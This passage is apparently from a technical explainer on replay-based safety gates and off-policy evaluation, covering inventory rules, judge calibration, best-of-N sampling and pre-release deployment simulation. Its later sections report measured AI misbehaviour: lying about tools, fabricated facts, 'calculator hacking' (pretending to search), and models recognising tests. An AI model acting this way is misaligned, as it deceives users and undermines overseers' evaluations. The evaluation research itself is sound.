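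where c is large enough for the bounds on all proposals to hold together. The allowance works like a transfer margin calculated separately for each proposal. It depends on how far the available shares are from the one needed, and on how sharply a zone's trips could respond to its neighbours' bonuses.

In a simulator built from 3.1 million New York trips, all the method's bounds held in 94% of logs without the allowance and in 98% with it. In the scenario where only the poorly served zones lost trips to their neighbours, a rule that relied on estimates broke the limit in 16% of its selections. The method with the allowance broke it in 2 of 3,571 selections, but achieved a smaller gain in trips.

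These results assume that only direct neighbours matter. When Kim and colleagues added effects that the method ignored, such as effects from zones two steps away, the bounds in most cases held in only 56% to 82% of logs. In the worst case, where effects followed the flow of trips between zones, the bounds held in 13% of logs, and more than half of the selections broke the limit. A statistical check for omitted effects flagged only 36% of those logs.

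### Demand that the old rule never met

*What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) explains that when a shop records sales instead of demand, its past stock levels determine how much high demand is missing from the log. *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand* (2026) adds that such records help in choosing a policy only within the range of demand that past stock levels covered.

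The missing demand affects a comparison only if one of the rules would have stocked more than the shop did. Suppose the shop had 60 units one day and sold them all. A rule with 55 units would have served 15 more customers than a rule with 40, saving €150, whether true demand was 60 or 100. But a rule with 80 units would have cost €20 more than the current rule if demand was 60, and saved €200 if demand was 100.

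*Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control* (2026) proves a general version of this for stock that arrives without delay. Capping demand at suitable levels does not change the differences between any policies that stay within those levels. Sales records may therefore be enough to identify the best policy, even though they do not reveal what its shortages cost.

If the candidate would hold more stock than the old rule, the analyst has to estimate the missing demand. To do this for their retail data, Huang and colleagues flagged days with suspiciously low sales as possible stock-outs and replaced those sales with the demand a statistical model predicted, given that demand was at least as high as sales. They also left out products with no sales on 20% or more of days, for which the correction would have mattered most. *Offline Dynamic Inventory and Pricing Strategy* (2025) deals with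 demand that also depends on earlier days. It offers a deliberately pessimistic version of its method because logs contain little information about long stock-outs.

### Estimating the margin from past gaps

Nobody can observe next month's conditions in advance, so Huang and colleagues suggest estimating ξ from earlier periods. The analyst goes back to a past date, replays two policies on the records before it and on the records after it, and calculates

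gap = |later gain − earlier gain|.

She repeats this for many pairs of policies and many dates, and takes a high percentile of the gaps. She also fits a model that predicts the gap from visible signs of change, such as more holidays or deeper discounts than before. The estimate of ξ is the larger of the two results.

Suppose the shop has gaps from 19 past months, and the largest is €30. If next month's gap is equally likely to have any rank among all 20 gaps, the chance that it exceeds €30 is 1/20, or 5%. With only 11 past months, the chance of exceeding the largest gap is 1/12, or about 8%.

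The gate can now fail in two ways. If the lower bound is too high with probability at most δ, and the live gap exceeds ξ with probability at most β, then

P(a candidate with a negative live gain passes) ≤ δ + β.

With a δ of 2.5% and a β of 5%, the limit is 7.5%. Logging more customers per month would narrow the interval but would not reduce β, which depends on the number of past months.

Testing more policies each month does not reduce β either, and pooling their gaps can hide a problem. Suppose the analyst compares 125 pairs of policies every month, and five pairs have very large gaps. Those five are only 4% of the gaps, so the 95th percentile excludes them, even though they occur every month and the search might choose one of those policies. Taking the largest gap in each month avoids this. Huang and colleagues use that maximum when they look back at how large ξ should have been, but their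 simpler estimate pools all the gaps.

Chance variation can also make the estimated margin far too large. If the shop's monthly savings have a standard deviation of €63 and nothing drifts, the gap between one month's saving and the previous year's average has a standard deviation of about €66. The gap would exceed €108 in one month out of ten. A shop that used €108 for ξ would reject nearly every useful rule. It would also count the replay's sampling error twice, because the gap already includes it. For a candidate chosen without looking at the records, the analyst could avoid this double counting by comparing ξ with the estimate instead of the lower bound.

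Past gaps reflect only the kinds of change that have already happened. If a rival opens next door for the first time, next month's gap is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the earlier ones, so β loses its meaning. The confidence interval doesn't account for this because it describes demand before the rival arrived. A larger margin might be enough, but we can't calculate that from the log.

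Both gains in each gap come from replays, so the gaps also leave out customers' reactions and effects on other branches. The same is true of the reserve-price rule, whose replayed lift fell by only 3.8 percentage points between seasons. To include these effects, the shop would need to compare replayed gains with actual gains from past launches, as Amazon's researchers did for two ordering policies. Most shops have had too few launches to calculate a percentile this way.

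### Forecasting the change

If the gain is changing steadily, the analyst can forecast it. Suppose a candidate's replayed saving falls by €8 a month, from €94 in January to €6 in December. The average is €50, but a straight line through the twelve months predicts a loss of €2 next January.

The forecast is less precise than the average. If monthly savings vary around the line with a standard deviation of €63, the 95% interval for next January's expected saving is ±€86, compared with ±€40 for an average of twelve months without a trend.

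Chandak, Jordan and colleagues build a gate on such forecasts. They use importance weighting to estimate how each policy would have done in every past episode, fit a curve to the estimates, and extend it into the future. A candidate passes only if its forecast lower bound is above the baseline's forecast upper bound, a strict comparison like that of Jagerman and colleagues. They use separate records to search for a candidate and to test it.

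Their guarantee requires a smooth trend that the chosen type of curve can describe and that past actions don't influence. The later method of Chandak, Shankar and colleagues allows actions to influence future conditions, but assumes that the way conditions change stays fixed, so an analyst can learn it from the past.

Many changes are seasonal, and a straight line misses them. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, reuse past records that share a feature with the target date, such as the month or the day of the week. Each matching record gets the extra weight

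1 / (share of records with that feature),

and the others get zero. If the shop wants to evaluate its email policy for Saturdays, each Saturday record gets an extra weight of 7. A discount sent to a regular customer already has a weight of 5, so its total weight is 35.

As in doubly robust estimation, a reward model then corrects for differences that the feature does not explain. Suppose customers spent €20 last December and will spend €23 this December, but the model predicts a rise of only €2. The estimate will be €1 too low on average. A more specific feature usually reduces this bias but leaves fewer matching records. With a one-year log, an estimate for December would depend on a single December.

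In simulations with eight seasons a year, Shimizu and colleagues' method followed seasonal changes better than ordinary weighting or a fitted trend. When the seasons explained little of the change, it did no better than the others. They also used a month of data from a video app to train policies for the following month, and measured the share of each video that users watched. Their best version averaged 1.67, compared with 1.48 for the best existing method. If the ten runs were independent, this difference is smaller than its standard error. Both figures are off-policy estimates, because nobody deployed the policies.

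A margin is still needed with forecasting. *Adaptive Estimation and Optimal Control in Offline Contextual MDPs without Stationarity* (2026) bounds the error of an offline value estimate, and the bound includes a separate term for the size of the shift that does not shrink with more records.

### How InvEvolve chooses a policy

InvEvolve, a system by Huang and colleagues, combines the transfer margin with an automated search in which a language model writes the ordering rules. The researchers trained GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model, on ten practice problems, giving it a reward of 1 for a valid rule that cost less than the best of five standard rules and 0 otherwise. The standard rules include three that the shop has considered: ordering up to a target, doing so with a cap, and ordering the same quantity every day.

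The system chooses a policy for each new period as follows:

1. The manager names one of the standard rules as the reference, which serves as the baseline.
2. The system replays the other standard rules and the policy now in use against the reference. Among those with a lower bound of at least ξ, the one with the highest upper bound becomes the "champion". If none qualifies, the reference does.
3. The language model writes a new candidate after seeing how the earlier ones performed.
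4. The candidate becomes the new champion if it passes a safety gate, L(candidate against reference) ≥ ξ, and an improvement gate, L(candidate against champion) ≥ ε + ξ. Here ε is the smallest improvement that counts.
5. After at most 60 rounds, the system looks at every valid policy it has tried. It deploys the one with the highest upper bound against the reference among those that pass the safety gate, and falls back on the reference if none do.

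The last step can deploy a candidate that never became champion. Suppose ξ is €10 and ε is €5, and the interval for the champion's gain over the reference is €20 to €80. A new candidate's gain has an interval of €25 to €95 over the reference and €2 to €18 over the champion. The candidate fails the improvement gate because the lower bound on its gain over the champion is below the required €15. But it passes the safety gate, and its upper bound against the reference is higher than the champion's, so the system deploys it.

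### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- Transfer: for every pair of policies that the system compares, the live gain differs from the expected replayed gain by at most ξ.
- Valid intervals: all the intervals in a period hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, even though the model uses earlier results to write new candidates.
- Search coverage: in every round, the model has at least a probability q of writing a candidate good enough to be sure of passing both gates when the intervals hold.

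A candidate meets the last condition only if its true replayed gain over the reference is at least ξ plus twice the radius, and its true replayed gain over the champion is at least ε + ξ plus twice the radius.

Theorem 2 concerns a single period. With J rounds, the probability that the system promotes a candidate that is no worse than the reference in live use, and better than the previous champion by at least ε, is at least

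1 − δ − (1 − q)ᴶ.

The last term is the chance that the model never produces a good enough candidate. With δ = 0.05 and 60 rounds, the guarantee is about 90% if q is 5%, but only 40% if q is 1%. The guarantee applies to a promoted candidate, but the system may finally deploy a different one.

Huang and colleagues do not measure q, and it could easily be zero. With the Hoeffding radius of 0.41 from the earlier 100-day example, a candidate would need a true gain of at least 0.83 plus ξ, and the largest possible gain is 1. If no such candidate exists, the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. With 365 days, the requirement falls to 0.43 plus ξ.

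Theorem 3 covers T periods in a row. It compares the deployed policies with the best policy whose gain is large enough to be sure of passing the safety gate. Let q̄ be the probability that a round produces a policy within ν of that best one. With probability at least

1 − the sum over all periods of [δ + (1 − q̄)ᴶ],

every deployed policy is at least as good as its reference, and the total shortfall from the best such policy is at most the sum over all periods of

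ν + 2r(π̃) + 2r(d) + 2ξ.

Here d is the deployed policy, π̃ is a near-best policy that the search found, and r is the radius. The limit can be tightened by dropping the term 2r(π̃), which is unnecessary by the earlier argument for choosing by upper bound.

The proof of safety uses only the first two assumptions, so a poor search can make the system useless but not unsafe. The risk of failure still adds up over time. With a δ of 5% each month, the chance of at least one failure in a year is at most 60%. To lower that yearly limit to 5%, the shop would need a δ of about 0.4% a month, which makes the Hoeffding radius 14% wider.

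### What the success rates measure

Huang and colleagues tested InvEvolve on 30 artificial demand series and 30 series from a public set of retail transactions. The system used 100 days of artificial data or 365 days of retail data to choose a rule, and they calculated the rule's costs over the next 30 days. They counted the test as a success if the rule cost less than the best of the five standard rules.

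| Test | InvEvolve | Other methods | Average saving in successful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial demand | 25 of 30 (83%) | Same model before training: 13 of 30 (43%) | 15.9% |
| Retail demand | 20 of 30 (67%) | Two deep-learning methods: 16 of 30 (53%) and 11 of 30 (37%) | 9.2% |

With only 30 cases, the 95% intervals for the two success rates run from about 65% to 94% and from 47% to 83%. The first rate, 83%, may also be too high. The researchers used the best saved version of the trained model, and if they chose it by its success rate on the same 30 artificial cases, the winner's curse applies. Their plot shows the rate on those cases rising to 83% and then falling to 67% with more training. (The retail result is also 67%, but it comes from a separate test.)

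The success rates do not directly test the guarantee that the deployed policy's expected cost is no higher than the reference's. They compare the policy with the best of five standard rules, which is often a harder target than the reference, so a safe policy can count as a failure. When the system falls back on the reference, it can at best tie with that target. But a failure could also be a costly mistake, and the reported savings leave out the failures. In the retail test, if the ten unsuccessful cases had lost 18.4% on average, they would have cancelled out the savings in the other twenty.

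A direct test would count how often the deployed policy was worse than the reference. Huang and colleagues report neither this count nor how often the system used its fallback. Thirty cases would also be too few, because even if none involved a harmful policy, the true rate could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. One month of costs is also a noisy measure. A rule that saves €50 a month on average, with a standard deviation of €63, would cost more than the old rule in about 21% of months.

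A third experiment removed the problem of transfer by using demand distributions that never changed. The language model started from the capped rule, which orders the shortfall S up to a fixed limit, and found a variant that orders

min(K × S, c + a × S),

where K, c and a are adjustable numbers. With K = 0.7, c = 15 and a = 0.2, a shortfall of 10 units leads to an order of 7 and a shortfall of 40 to an order of 23. The shop's capped rule would order 10 and 15. The variant reacts less to small shortfalls and recovers faster from large ones.

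Across 96 combinations of demand, delivery time and shortage cost, the variant was more than 2% cheaper than the capped rule in 41 cases and more than 2% more expensive in 8. The variant becomes the capped rule when K = 1 and a = 0, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. The eight losses probably occurred because tuning was limited to 50 trials per rule.

### Where practice departs from the theory

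The proof that the intervals are valid requires fresh replay data for each candidate, but in the main experiments the model refined its rules on a single window of 100 or 365 days. The evaluation program also tuned each rule's numbers on that window before reporting the rule's cost, so the search tried many more rules than the 125 comparisons counted in the formula. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that reusing records breaks the proof's condition.

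They also replaced the Hoeffding radius in practice because it is so wide for short windows. The new radius groups the daily gains into weeks, which reduces the dependence between records, and applies Student's t:

radius = t × s_w/√k,

where k is the number of weeks and s_w is the standard deviation of the weekly averages. With 14 weeks, a δ of 0.05 and 125 comparisons, t is about 4.7. If the weekly averages have a standard deviation of 0.1, the radius is 0.13 instead of 0.41. But Appendix F of the paper calls this radius a heuristic and warns against using it to satisfy the assumption about valid intervals, unless the analyst adds a separate safeguard such as held-back data.

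The change can also affect which policy the system deploys. The weekly radius differs between candidates, unlike the Hoeffding radius, so the policy with the highest upper bound may have a lower estimate and a less certain gain than another surviving policy.

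## Replay gates for language models and agents

In InvEvolve a language model writes the ordering rules, but the policy under test can also be a language model. Suppose the shop uses one to answer customers' emails and is considering a newer model. The shop's log holds each email, the old model's reply and the customer's rating of that reply.

For a language model, the situation is the prompt it receives and the action is its whole reply. Two models rarely write exactly the same reply, so match-and-keep would discard almost every record. But the shop can run the new model on the logged emails without sending the replies to anyone. This gives it the candidate's reply to every logged email, so missing actions matter much less than they did for discounts that nobody had sent.

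No customer has read or rated the new replies, however, so a person or a second language model has to score them. The rerun also covers only one reply at a time. If the new model asks the customer a question, the log does not contain the answer.

### Why old ratings are hard to reuse

Instead of scoring new replies, the shop could try applying importance weights to the old ratings. But a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the ratios multiply as they do over a long series of orders. If the squared ratio averages 1.02 per token, the squared weight of a 500-token reply averages about 20,000. A log of 20,000 replies would then be about as informative as a single reply from the new model. Many companies also sell access to their models without revealing the token probabilities needed to compute the weights.

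*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested weighting on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. Even for a copy of the logging model, whose weights should all be 1, the effective sample size was only 26% of the log because the recomputed token probabilities were unreliable. For other models it was below 1%. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the estimates still ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, which is about chance.

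Smoothing evens out the weights but does not add any replies of the kind the new model would write. Landesberg and Narayan derive a lower limit on the standard error of any such estimate:

SE ≥ (σ/√n) × (a/√b) × √(1 + χ²).

Here a is the share of the new model's replies that fall in a region typical of that model, set at 90%, and b is the share of the old model's replies that fall there. χ² measures how differently the two models spread their replies within the region, and σ is the smallest noise in the scores there. For models that differed meaningfully from the old one, b was between 19% and 49%, which alone multiplies the standard error by 1.3 to 2.1. The paper reports overall factors of 24 to 61. If those are the product of the last two terms, most of the loss comes from the mismatch within the region. A factor of 24 means the shop would need 576 times as many records.

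### Calibrating a judge

Scoring new replies with a judge model avoids the weights, but the judge's scores may not match customers' ratings. Judges often favour long replies, for example. Landesberg and Narayan collect trusted scores for a small share of replies and use them to fit a curve f that converts a judge's score S into a predicted trusted score. The estimate is the average prediction over the new model's replies:

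V̂ = (1/n) Σ f(Sᵢ, xᵢ),

where x can include features such as the reply's length.

They fit the curve by isotonic regression, so it never falls as the judge's score rises. Suppose the shop has equal numbers of replies with judge scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90, and customers' average ratings for them are 50, 62, 58 and 75. Because 58 is below 62, isotonic regression replaces both with their average, 60. A new model with half its replies at 70 and half at 90 then has an estimated value of 67.5, although its average judge score is 80.

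More replies would narrow an uncalibrated interval but leave it centered around 80. In the Arena test, ordinary 95% intervals around raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. Landesberg and Narayan's intervals, which use a bias correction and a bootstrap that also allows for error in the curve, contained it about 95% of the time. When about 250 prompts (5%) had trusted scores, error in the curve made up about 90% of the variance. Unlimited further judge scores would therefore have narrowed the interval by only about 5%, so extra money is better spent on trusted scores.

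With that 5%, the method ordered 99% of model pairs correctly, at one fourteenth of the cost of getting trusted scores for everything. The average over all settings was 94%. The trusted scores came from GPT-5, another language model, so the experiment shows that a cheaper judge can stand in for an expensive one, but it doesn't show that either agrees with customers.

A curve fitted to the old model's replies can also be wrong for a new model. Landesberg and Narayan therefore collect some trusted scores for each new model and test whether the average prediction error is zero. The curve passed this test for three models but overstated the value of a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31, so they report no absolute value for that model.

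Passing the audit is weak evidence that the predictions are unbiased if the audit uses few trusted scores. With 50 trusted scores and prediction errors that have a standard deviation of 15 points, the audit would miss a bias of 3 points about 70% of the time. A gate is safer if it adds the average error to the estimate and includes the uncertainty in that average in the interval.

### Corrections from an older model's replies

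Often the only human scores are for the old model's replies. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, use them to correct the judge:

V̂ = (average judge score of the new replies) + Σ wᵢ × (human scoreᵢ − judge scoreᵢ).

The sum runs over the old replies that people have scored, and the weights add up to 1. To choose the weights, the method represents each prompt and reply as a list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar texts close together. It then finds the weights that bring the weighted set of old replies as close as possible to the set of new ones, a problem known as optimal transport. In its basic form, each old reply's weight is the share of new replies that are closer to it than to any other scored reply.

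Suppose the judge overrates long replies by 10 points and scores short ones correctly. If 20% of the old replies and 80% of the new ones are long, an unweighted correction subtracts 2 points when it should subtract 8. The method subtracts 8 as long as each new reply's nearest neighbour has a similar length.

Xiang and colleagues tested this 200 times on artificial data, with 1,000 scored and 2,000 unscored samples each time. As the two models grew further apart, nearly all the ordinary importance weights fell close to zero, and so did the correction based on them. The new method had the lowest average error throughout. They also prove that its estimate converges to the true value if either the weighting or the judge becomes accurate as the data grow. A gate also needs a limit on how far the estimate may be off for a given log, which convergence does not provide.

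The embedding also has to capture whatever causes the judge's errors. "Your refund will arrive in 5 days" and "Your refund will arrive in 50 days" may have very similar embeddings, although only one of them is true.

### When users choose the model

Some services let users pick a model, so comparing models in the log also means comparing different groups of users. Suppose half the users prefer concise summaries and rate a concise model 9 and a detailed one 5, while the other half rate the concise model 4 and the detailed one 8. If everyone picks the model they prefer, the logged ratings average 9 for the concise model and 8 for the detailed one. If the service assigned models at random, both would average 6.5.

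Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine a replay with a small randomised experiment. The replay supplies each model's replies, and the experiment supplies the rule for scoring them. If r(x, m) is the average rating of reply m to prompt x in the experiment, the value of a model is

V = E[r(x, m)], with x drawn from the users' prompts and m from the model's replies to x.

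The paper proves that these two sources are enough to determine the value. The large log of users' own choices is not needed, though it can make the estimate more precise. In tests on artificial data and on stored replies for summarisation and coding tasks, none of the six ways of using that log was best in every case.

The proof assumes that the experiment uses the same mix of prompts as the target population and contains replies like those in the replay. It also assumes that users' ratings depend on the reply and not on the model's name. The reply may depend on the prompt but not on unrecorded facts about the user. This rules out conversations with several rounds, because the user's reactions shape the later prompts.

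The theorem covers only models included in the experiment. The same formula could score a new model if users had already rated replies like its own. Otherwise, the shop would have to rely on a judge or run an experiment with the new model, which would create the exposure that a gate is meant to control.

### Choosing how many replies to draw

In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N replies to a prompt, and the user receives the one that a scoring model rates highest. A larger N always raises the expected score, but true quality may peak and then fall if the scoring model gives high scores to replies that only look good.

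Importance weighting is easier here because the method only chooses among replies that the current model could write. If a logged reply scores higher than a share F of the model's other replies to the same prompt, its weight is

w = N × F^(N−1).

The analyst can estimate F by drawing more replies from the model, so she does not need token probabilities. With N = 8, a reply at the 90th percentile has a weight of 3.8 and one at the median has a weight of 0.06.

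*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* uses these weights in a doubly robust estimate. Its rule for choosing N works as follows:

1. Fix a list of values of N. For each logged prompt and each N, calculate the prompt's contribution to the estimated value, and subtract its contribution for N = 1.
2. Average these differences to get the estimated improvement Δ̂(N) and its standard error SE(N).
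3. Multiply each prompt's deviation from the average by a random draw from a standard normal distribution, using the same draw for every N. Recalculate the averages, divide each by its standard error and record the largest. Repeat this 2,000 times and let c be the 95th percentile of the results.
4. Calculate L(N) = Δ̂(N) − c × SE(N).
5. Use the N with the highest L(N) if that bound is positive. Otherwise, use N = 1.

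The third step makes the bounds hold simultaneously. It accounts for the similarity between estimates for neighbouring values of N, so c is usually smaller than with a Bonferroni correction. Suppose c is 2.1, the estimated improvements for N = 4, 16 and 64 are 2, 3 and 4 points, and their standard errors are 0.6, 1 and 2.5. The lower bounds are 0.74, 0.9 and −1.25, so the rule picks N = 16, whereas choosing the highest estimate would pick N = 64.

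The paper tests the rule on school mathematics problems, using 3,973 logged prompts with one known reward each. For one pairing of language model and scoring model, N = 1 was best, so any larger N did harm. Choosing N by estimate picked a harmful value in 73 of 100 repetitions and lost 0.82 percentage points of accuracy on average. The rule reduced these figures to 14 of 100 and 0.19 points.

A harm rate of 14% is still well above the theory's large-sample limit of 5%. At N = 256 the effective sample size was only about 25, and nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 85% of the time for this pairing and 75% for another. When the researchers added N = 512 to the list, the harm rate rose to 33%. A version with plain weighting instead of the doubly robust estimate did harm in only 1% of repetitions, but it missed more of the possible improvement when a larger N was useful. With a better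 scoring model, for example, it gained only 0.4 of the available 3.1 points. An analyst could instead exclude any N with a small effective sample size before looking at the rewards.

### Certifying the worst tenth of replies

A model with a high average score may still write some very bad replies. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *StepCOPS*, therefore select models by a lower quantile, here the score that 90% of a model's replies reach or exceed. They compare 24 candidates: six models, each with two sets of instructions and two settings for how much randomness the model uses. The prompts come from 11 public benchmarks. Three judge models score each reply from 0 to 100, and the final score is

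median of the three − 0.2 × (highest − lowest),

cut off at 0 and 100. Disagreement between the judges therefore lowers the score.

The procedure uses two separate sets of prompts:

1. On 4,000 prompts, calculate the 7.5th percentile of each candidate's scores. This is its proposed floor, c.
2. On 2,500 new prompts, count the replies with scores below c. Call this number X.
3. Calculate the probability that a binomial variable with 2,500 trials and a 10% chance per trial is X or lower. This is the candidate's p-value.
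4. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest. Compare the lowest with 0.05/24, the next with 0.05/23 and so on. Certify floors until a comparison fails, then stop.
5. Deploy the candidate with the highest certified floor. Keep back all of them if no certified floor reaches a minimum chosen in advance.

A candidate passes the strictest comparison if at most 207 of its 2,500 scores are below its floor. If the floor were above the true 10th percentile, at least 250 scores would fall below it on average.

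The fourth step is Holm's procedure, a shortcut for closed testing. Closed testing rejects a hypothesis only if it can also reject every combination of hypotheses that includes it. Holm's thresholds can rise while the chance of certifying any floor that is too high stays at or below 5%. If m of the 24 floors are too high, the procedure can certify at most 24 − m others before the first of these, so the threshold for that floor is at most 0.05/m. The chance that any of the m p-values is that low is at most m × 0.05/m, or 5%. Bonferroni uses 0.05/24 throughout, so Holm's procedure certifies every floor that Bonferroni does and sometimes more.

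In 500 trials, the candidate with the highest average score, 82.4, had a 10th percentile of 49.6. StepCOPS's selections averaged 78.6, with a 10th percentile of 65.1. Its certified floor averaged 62.4, compared with 60.9 using Bonferroni.

Some reported results do not fit the stated settings. With independent prompts, a 7.5th percentile calculated from 4,000 scores would almost never exceed the true 10th percentile, so nearly every certified floor should be valid. Even Bonferroni should certify about 21 of the 24 candidates. Shihab and colleagues report that all certified floors were valid in 96% of trials and that StepCOPS certified 10.8 candidates on average, against 7.4 for Bonferroni. The proof does not depend on these figures, but they are weak evidence for the size of the improvement.

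The guarantee covers the judges' scores on this mix of benchmarks, because those are the only data that the tests use. To apply it to live results, the shop would need the assumption that

10th percentile of offline scores ≤ 10th percentile of live results,

with both on the same scale. This holds if the offline score never exceeds the live result. A weaker condition gives a weaker floor. If the judges overrate a reply by more than 5 points at most 2% of the time, a certified floor of 62 for the 10th percentile of scores implies a floor of 57 for the 12th percentile of live results.

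The shop cannot check this assumption from the log alone and needs some live results or trusted scores. Shihab and colleagues checked it on 140 combinations of policy and task in simulated robot control. The assumption held for 76% of them with clipped doubly robust scores and for 94% with deliberately pessimistic ones.

### Rerunning past conversations before release

OpenAI has compared such a replay with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations with an earlier model, remove its last reply and have the new model write a replacement. A judge model checks the replacement for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers apply the same checks to the new model's real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March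 2026.

The next table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.

| Behaviour | Previous model, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
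| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that replay forecasts of behaviour rates were off by a median factor of 1.5 across releases. Among kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. But nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. Over all 20 behaviours, the replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

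The researchers fixed the final forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before they looked at its live results. Their charts show error bars of one standard error for sampling, but no interval for the future rate, which would need to allow for much more than sampling error. The calculator-hacking forecast corresponds to about three cases in 200,000 conversations, so an ordinary 95% interval would have an upper limit of about 4.4 per 100,000. The live rate was eight times that. A gate would have passed the model on this behaviour because the rate was predicted to fall, but it tripled.

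To find the cause, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the replay and the live system, such as how tools worked, rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A shop could estimate a transfer margin the same way, by replaying its current model on that model's own log and comparing the results with the recorded ones.

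Real conversations also reduce the risk that a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 99% to 100% of records from standard benchmarks as tests, but only about 5% of real or replayed conversations. This is another reason a floor certified on benchmarks may not hold in live use.

Outsiders usually cannot see a company's logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with these conversations and 1.75 with recent private ones. Sheahan and Carroll found far larger errors for behaviours involving tool use or independent work, which are rare in the public data.

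### Conversations and agents

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as searching a website or editing files. Suppose a log shows the page that appeared after the old agent clicked on a product in an online store. If the new agent clicks on a different product, the log may not contain the next page. The analyst cannot run the new agent on the live site to get that page, because the agent might place real orders.

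Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. A second model, asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had none of these aids, the figure was 11.6%. Looking realistic to a model doesn't establish that the simulated sessions produce failures at the right rate, but when the team simulated GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

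In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a simulator on logged sessions alone. The simulator is a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into an encoded version of the next page. The agent reads the result and chooses an action, the simulator produces another page, and the cycle repeats. A separate model predicts the rewards, and the agent's estimated value is its average total reward over many simulated sessions. They report that these estimates rank agents accurately on several tasks.

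Their simulator also favours pages that lead to actions the new agent is likely to take. In the real environment, the next page depends on what has happened so far, not on what the agent will probably do later. The formula multiplies by the new agent's probabilities without dividing by the old agent's. That division would make the factor that favours some pages equal to 1, removing its effect. Favouring these pages can therefore bias an agent's estimated value even if the simulator has learned the environment perfectly. This bias might not change a ranking, but it could change whether an agent passes a gate, which compares its value with a threshold.

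### Rare severe failures

Rare failures barely change an average. If a model makes a disastrous mistake once in 100,000 replies and each mistake lowers a reply's score by 100 points, its average score falls by only 0.001 points. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the shop would need about 860 million replies for a 95% normal interval with a radius of 0.001 points. A 10th percentile is no better, because it does not depend on how bad the worst replies are.

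Counting failures directly takes far fewer replies. If each reply fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If the shop sees no failures in n trials, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Whether that bound is low enough depends on how many replies the model will write after release.

| Trials with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million live replies |
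|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

A gate can require both a lower bound on the average gain and an upper bound on the failure rate. If the shop checks 20 kinds of failure and wants all the bounds to hold simultaneously, a Bonferroni correction raises each bound from 3/n to about 6/n. If the judge has only a 60% chance of detecting each failure, independently of the others, the bound for a single kind rises from 3/n to 5/n.

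Finding unfamiliar kinds of failure takes even more data. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 conversations for new misbehaviour, assuming their audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. After allowing for up to ten new kinds at once, they could rule out only rates above 0.00286%, nearly seven times the 3/n bound.

The shop can confirm lower failure rates by testing risky prompts more often. Suppose it knows that only 1% of its prompts could lead to a particular failure. If it tests 100,000 of those and sees no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003% for those prompts and 0.00003% overall. The overall bound holds only if the other 99% of prompts can't cause that failure.

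All these bounds assume independent trials on prompts like those the model will receive in deployment. A user who is trying to cause a failure can repeat and refine a prompt until it works, so a bound computed from ordinary conversations does not apply. New tools can also create failures that no logged prompt would trigger. Anthropic investigated a cybersecurity incident involving its Claude Mythos 5 model and reported that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment that severe.
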